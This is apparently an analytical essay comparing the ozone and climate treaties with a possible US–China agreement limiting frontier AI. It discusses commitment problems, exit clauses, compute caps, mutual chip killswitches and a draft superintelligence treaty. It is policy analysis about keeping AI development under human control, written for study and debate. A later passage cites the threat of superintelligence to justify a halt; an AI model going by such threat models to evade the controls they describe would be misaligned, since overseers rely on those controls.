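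The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. It is also due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

Letting countries choose their own pledges did not settle who pays. At the Baku climate talks in 2024, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. Rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, and the final text called on everyone to work towards the larger sum. One year at $300 billion is about 130 times what the ozone fund received in its first 17 years. When the United States stops contributing, the other donors have to pay more or the recipients get less.

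The COP31 summit in Antalya, Turkey, which closed two days late on 22 November 2026, was the first UN climate summit since Copenhagen to end without a main agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the main text, according to Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026). The European Union, Britain, Panama and others then rejected the weakened draft, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026).

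Money also divided the parties. The year before, governments had set a goal of tripling finance for adaptation, but in Antalya they could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which supports developing countries, blame the European Union for the pact's collapse. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weak terms on finance. They also list the EU's carbon charge on imports among the grievances.

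Delegates still agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, though Carbon Brief considers several of these outcomes limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries adopted a target of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. A smaller group can set such a target without the consent of Saudi Arabia or the European Union, but the group cannot bind countries that stay out.

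### Why did the results differ?

Barrett attributes the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols to enforcement. A treaty has to require substantial cuts while also getting countries to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol did all three. Kyoto's negotiators focused on targets and left enforcement for later, so they could bring in more countries only by asking less of them. After the United States pulled out, for example, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify.

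Barrett recommends that negotiators work out which promises they can enforce before deciding how much to promise. He also recommends separate treaties for separate gases and industries. The Montreal Protocol offers some support for separate treaties. Many of the chemicals it phased out also warm the planet, and by 2007 it had cut greenhouse gas emissions by about four times the Kyoto Protocol's target.

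A trade ban as simple as Montreal's would not work for a treaty on all greenhouse gases, though. Customs officers can tell whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they can't see how much greenhouse gas was emitted in making a steel beam. The Montreal negotiators considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea as impractical.

Sunstein puts more weight on what each country expected to gain at home, which fits the American reversal between 1987 and 1997. In a reply published with his article, Orszag and Dinan argue that Americans might instead support climate action as insurance against catastrophe. Estimates of average damage can leave out the value of such insurance.

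A rival explanation is that industry interests differed. American companies that were close to having substitutes could accept a CFC treaty, while companies that sold or burned fossil fuels fought limits on carbon. The timing supports this explanation, since the American CFC industry began to change its position in 1986, before there was a CFC treaty. But companies also invest in substitutes because they expect regulation, so their interests depend partly on what governments do.

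Scientific agreement seems to matter less. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 alarmed governments, but they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Global carbon dioxide emissions grew by 32% between 1988 and 2004, even as climate scientists increasingly agreed that humans were warming the planet. Scientific warnings probably matter most when they change what governments expect to lose.

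These explanations overlap, because cheap substitutes reduced the cost of the ozone treaty, won over the companies and made the trade ban believable. Two cases cannot show which effect mattered most, especially since scholars chose them because one succeeded so well. Barrett accepts that the ozone problem was unusually easy.

### How AI compares

Frontier AI shares some of the features that helped the ozone talks and some that hurt the climate talks.

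| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | Ban on CFCs and products containing them | Hard to apply to goods made with fossil fuels | Possible for chips, hard for models |
| Funds for joiners | Small, with costs that experts could estimate | Very large and disputed | Small for safeguards, very large for giving up a frontier programme |
| Substitutes | Nearly ready in 1987 | Much cheaper now than in 1997 | Available for some uses |
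| Gain from staying outside | Modest | Large for energy exporters and heavy industry | Possibly a decisive lead |

Trade measures could work for advanced chips, which are physical goods that few companies can make. Belfield's proposal to sell these chips only to countries with certified safety rules is similar to the Montreal ban. But members could not extend the ban to everything made with AI, because a drug that a model helped design looks like any other drug. Members also could not stop outsiders from downloading open models.

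A ban on trade with non-members also works only if the members make up enough of the market. If the United States and its allies act without China, countries outside the agreement can turn to Chinese chips and models, but if China joins too, those countries have almost no other suppliers. Trade measures are therefore better suited to bringing in third countries after an American–Chinese deal than to producing that deal. Any country could escape the Montreal ban by joining the treaty, whereas American chip controls set no safety conditions that China could meet to have them lifted.

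A fund could help pay for safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to chips with built-in controls is getting countries to adopt them, more than making them work. It suggests that development banks or special funds subsidise the chips' first use in public services such as health care and farming. If the controls added 5% to 10% to the price of a chip, as in Aarne and Petrie's illustration, a country that ordered $1 billion of chips would need an extra $50 million to $100 million. Experts could check such a figure, as they did for new refrigerator factories. Nobody can calculate what a country loses by giving up a frontier programme, so an offer to compensate it would probably lead to disputes like those over climate finance.

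Barrett warns that such a fund may only shift the free-rider problem. When the ozone treaty introduced compensation, the main difficulty became getting rich countries to pay.

The analogy between ozone and AI is weakest on substitutes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to halt advanced AI development outside a single international body, cites the switch from CFCs to the safer hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as a precedent. A refrigerator cools just as well with either. A hospital may do as well with a system built only to read scans as with a frontier model, but a company that wants an agent to run its software projects would be worse off with a narrow system, and so would an army. An approach to AI that avoids one hazard may also create another. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase them down.

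Substitutes may be easier to find for particular risky practices than for frontier AI as a whole. A developer that filters text about biological hazards out of its training data, for example, still has a model that most customers want. Governments could copy the ozone treaty's technical panel by asking engineers which practices have a workable alternative, and then phase those practices out for everyone. Companies that already had the alternative would have a commercial reason to support the phase-out.

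Staying out of an AI agreement could be far more rewarding than it was with CFCs. In the earlier example, suppose a country loses 12 points by joining instead of 4, because it has to give up its own frontier programme. It then does 11 points better outside. Even if it would lose access to the whole world market by staying out, at 10 points, it would still need a payment of more than 1 point to join. The reward for staying out also grows as members hold back. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used in training. A country outside the treaty that was once far behind could buy enough chips to reach the cap and roughly catch up with the leaders. Finke thinks members might then want to leave.

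A deal on frontier AI, however, needs far fewer parties at the start. Climate negotiators must satisfy nearly 200 governments, while the leading AI developers are in only two countries. Barrett explains that repeated dealings can sustain full cooperation between two players, but may not among three or more if the players can renegotiate. The United States and China could therefore enforce a limit on each other, much as the European Union did over steel, if each could detect a breach in time and had something the other would hate to lose.

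## What would hold an AI bargain together as power and politics change?

Rivals can sign an AI agreement that leaves them all better off and still be unable to keep it. One of them may grow strong enough to demand new terms, or a new government may reject the old ones. A state that expects this may refuse to sign at all.

### A fair deal that cannot last

In 1995 Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it. This can happen even if each side knows exactly what the other wants and neither is unusually greedy.

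Suppose an AI deal gives two equally matched states 10 points of benefit a year to share for ten years, or 100 points in all. If they raced instead, the race would waste a fifth of the remaining benefit and the winner would take the rest. Each has a 50% chance of winning a race today, so each expects 40 points from racing. An even split gives each 50 points, which looks fair and is better than racing.

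Now suppose both know that in two years A will be certain to win a race. A could then get 64 of the remaining 80 points by racing, so it will not settle for less, which leaves B at most 16. Even if A gives B all 20 points from the first two years, B ends up with 36 and would do better by racing now. The race wastes 20 points that the two could have shared, but A cannot prevent it with a promise, because it would later break any promise to give B more than 16 of the last 80 points.

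Powell's general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that bargaining breaks down if the amount one side could seize by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, A's expected result from racing rises by 24 points, from 40 to 64, while the deal saves only 20.

| A's chance of winning a race in two years | B's total if A then drives the hardest bargain | The most A can believably offer B |
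|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 | 68 |
| 70% | 29 | 55 |
| 90% | 16 | 42 |
| 100% | 10 | 36 |

(The middle column assumes an even split for the first two years. B needs at least 40.)

A greater shared danger makes the problem easier to solve. If a race would waste 30% instead of 20%, A could offer B up to 44 points even in the last row, which is more than the 35 B would expect from racing.

Fearon stresses that a weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later, so there was little point in proposing it. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum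 LessWrong, applies his argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it.

How much this matters for AI depends on how suddenly AI shifts power. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that adoption is slow, the balance of power will change gradually and the parties can adjust the terms in response. The problem is worst if a small lead in AI research quickly becomes a decisive one.

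### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Expecting to win makes a state reluctant to share, but being unsure who will win can make both sides more willing.

In the earlier race for a prize worth 100 points, a disaster costs each side 100. We can suppose that promising the loser 30% of the prize makes both sides careful enough to cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. If each has an even chance of winning, the promise raises each side's expected result from 20 points to 35. If one side has a 90% chance, the promise lowers its expected result from 52 points to 49, so it refuses. A side would sign only if it put its own chance of winning at about 84% or less.

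Scholars call this a "veil of uncertainty". The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used the idea to explain how people with conflicting interests can agree on a constitution, and the political scientist Oran Young applied it to international institutions. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign the windfall clause early for the same reason.

The earlier rough estimate of America's odds of winning, 61% to 66%, is well below 84%, so the United States should still be willing to sign. But the states must actually be unsure who will win, because if each is confident of winning, neither will see much use in insurance. This uncertainty also helps only with getting the bargain signed. Once the winner is known, the loser still has to get what it was promised.

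### Fixed terms and ways out

One remedy is to make the deal temporary, which limits how long a state can be stuck with a bad one. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements on economics, security, human rights and the environment. She found that states were more likely to set an end date when they were unsure how the gains would turn out.

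Her best-known case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever before seeing how the treaty worked. The parties settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. In 1995, having seen how the treaty worked, they extended it indefinitely.

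Finke surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties and recommends a fixed period for a limit on the computing power used in AI training.

| Agreement | Length | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | No exit for about 14 years | Two years |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, then 5-year extensions | Six months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Three months |
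| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited, but no exit for 3 years | One year |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus up to 2 | Four months |

None of the treaties in Finke's survey states a condition that would make its limits unnecessary. They mostly cover what happens when a dissatisfied member wants to leave. An AI agreement needs such a condition, because the parties would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

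Nobody can yet specify what would make it safe to lift the limits. Finke proposes that the parties set up an organisation at the start to work this out while the limits are in force. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they agreed to protect it, though that convention imposed no limits in the meantime. After five years the parties would vote on the organisation's conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Finke wants the governments to decide because some will be more worried about AI than others, and an independent body might be too strict or too lax for them.

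A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe. Finke also warns that developers could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as the limits end, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. Finke gives reasons for a fixed period, but none for choosing five years over three or seven.

Finke sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then be free of the limit before an outsider could build a data centre and catch up. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits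 from other treaties. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members do not accept that it legally left.

This scenario leaves out a drawback of short notice. If the United States or China leaves, the other gets only four months' warning.

End dates also don't help a state in B's position, which needs protection against losing a good deal rather than being stuck with a bad one. A two-year deal would give B 10 points and then leave it to negotiate a renewal just as A became unbeatable. The existing trade truce has this weakness because it depends on a series of short suspensions, and at each deadline whichever side has gained leverage can use it. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States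 was due to expire in late November, about six weeks before the truce itself.

### Small steps and off switches

Fearon suggests a more direct remedy, in which a rising state limits or hands over some of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear. In European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. An AI agreement can do this unusually well because it limits what would shift the balance of power. If a cap on training held A's chance of winning in two years to 70%, A could offer B as much as 55 points, well above the 40 B needs.

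Trading in small steps also helps, especially when the goods are themselves a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell shows that patient states can usually keep making concessions if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A concession that changes it all at once, such as giving up a mountain pass, is more dangerous. If fighting wastes a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession has to shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points before war is certain. A method for automating AI research might shift them that much, but a shipment of 10,000 chips would not come close.

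A third approach is to give each side the power to stop the other's AI systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's large chip clusters. New chips could instead need regular approval from several countries to keep running, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if a party withdrew. The first two options would need hardware like the guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie describe.

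An off switch could make things worse if it rewards whoever uses it first. Fearon compares states facing this kind of incentive to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Expecting to meet again does not restrain them, because the loser would be dead. Suppose state A has a 70% chance of winning a race if it switches off state B's data centres first, but only a 30% chance if B moves first. The gap is 40 points, and by Powell's formula patient states can no longer trust any settlement once it reaches 25. A switch that stops both sides' data centres at once would avoid this problem, since neither could use it to get ahead.

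Advanced AIs might eventually offer other ways to ensure that promises are kept. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that they could make credible commitments that humans cannot, but governments would first have to trust the AIs.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could be made safe, possibly for decades.

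The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either could refuse. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

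The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computation alone would soon do little to limit what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²² after three years.

An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment first. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

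| Party | Gives up | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead, larger models, secrecy about training | Lower shared risk, a veto, insurance against losing the race |
| China | Its chance to overtake, secrecy about chips and training | Lower shared risk, an equal veto, an end to the American advantage |
| Other states | Any frontier programme, with no council vote at first | Lower shared risk, use of existing AI, possible access to infrastructure |

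The package clearly meets the first of the six conditions, a shared hazard, for anyone who believes in the hazard. Whether it beats having no deal depends on how large they think the hazard is. In the worked example, suppose a halt cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 5% but erases the leader's advantage, so that each side has an even chance of the prize when work resumes. The leader would expect 42.5 points instead of 36, and the follower 42.5 instead of 4. Both gain, but the follower gains about six times as much, so the leader would accept only if *k* were below about 0.17. If racing carries a 40% risk, the leader gains 40.5 points and the follower 64.5, and the leader would accept at any *k* below about 0.63. Both cases ignore any loss from waiting decades for the prize. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would cede the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of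 extinction should justify it, but that neither government was worried enough in 2025.

Checking compliance is plausible for large training runs but much harder for research, though Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track and interview. Developers would also have to show inspectors all their code and data for any run above 10²² operations, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both the US and Chinese governments. Sharing these secrets matters less while the treaty bans training frontier models, but it would matter a great deal if the treaty collapsed.

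The draft is weakest in how it responds to a breach. Members can demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only if the council agrees unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on its own spies and satellites. Existing chips would also remain in place, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the treaty openly might move fast. Other members could threaten a small state with air strikes or confiscate its chips, but they could hardly do so to a nuclear power. For the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, the strict exit terms are therefore little more than a promise.

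Finke's proposal and the draft treaty also handle disagreement in opposite ways. Finke's limits end unless the parties agree to keep them, so a government that thinks AI is safe can wait for them to expire. Under the draft treaty, the limits stay unless both council members agree to lift them, so the more worried government can keep them in place. A state unsure of its own future views would find Finke's terms easier to sign, while a state worried about its rival's future views would prefer the draft treaty.

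The last condition, support at home, is missing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and outline stages that could lead up to the treaty. The earliest include a joint pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a small part of these early steps.

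### The negotiation at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and, at the other, with the legislators, ministries, companies and voters at home who can block the result. Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". An agreement between two countries has to fall within both of their win-sets.

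In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. Neither party holds close to that many seats. Senators can also rule out a deal before negotiators finish it, as they did with a 95–0 vote before Kyoto. A president can avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the changing politics in Washington among the threats to the détente with China. A deal that included advanced chips would face opponents in both parties. A limit on dangerous training might do better, but Congress could still refuse to fund inspectors or to pass the laws that would bind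 American companies.

The administration is also divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the latest restrictions, according to China Money Network, and the heads of both departments sat beside Trump in Shenzhen while he called Xi a friend. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blame these divisions for the new rules and that Xi's team now has to "negotiate night and day" with friendlier parts of the administration.

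Chip makers would support some bargains and fight others. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) predicted that American technology executives would press for more leniency for their companies in China. Chip makers would welcome easier sales but not the draft superintelligence agreement, which would ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips, much of Nvidia's work. AI companies have mixed interests. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company loses less under a limit that binds every competitor than by slowing down alone, but it still loses revenue.

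Xi does not have to win over China's legislature, which approves what the party leadership has decided, so opponents in Beijing are more likely to obstruct a deal while carrying it out. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers benefit from the effort to replace American chips, so they and the officials running that effort have reason to resist a deal that brings American chips back. The armed forces would probably object to inspectors, and Alibaba and DeepSeek would probably object to limits on releasing their models. Outsiders can identify these interests much more easily than they can tell which ones prevail.

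Opposition at home can strengthen a negotiator. Suppose the United States and China are dividing a deal worth 100 points, and each government would accept any share above 20. They might settle on 50 each. If Congress will reject anything below 60, the American share has to fall between 60 and 80, and the American negotiator may get 70. But if China also needs at least 50, no deal is possible, because the two demands add up to 110.

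Domestic limits on what a leader can concede help in bargaining only if the other side believes in them and still has room to give way. American presidents have an advantage because Beijing can see the votes in Congress, while Xi would have trouble convincing anyone that he faced such limits. But those votes also give Beijing reason to doubt that the United States will keep its word. A leader may sign in good faith and then fail to win approval at home, as happened to Carter with SALT II. Putnam called this "involuntary" defection.

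Trump gave up some of this advantage in Shenzhen when he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". A leader who presents a deal as a personal matter cannot easily claim that Congress is making him ask for more. He also reminds the other side that the deal might end when he leaves office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

International agreements can also help governments adopt policies that would otherwise fail at home. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Some officials in each country already wanted these policies but could not get them adopted until the other countries' commitments strengthened their case. An AI agreement could help safety rules pass in the same way. Opponents of such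 rules in Washington argue that China would race ahead, and Chinese opponents can say the same about the United States. If each government accepted a limit that the other could check, supporters of regulation in both countries could answer that argument.
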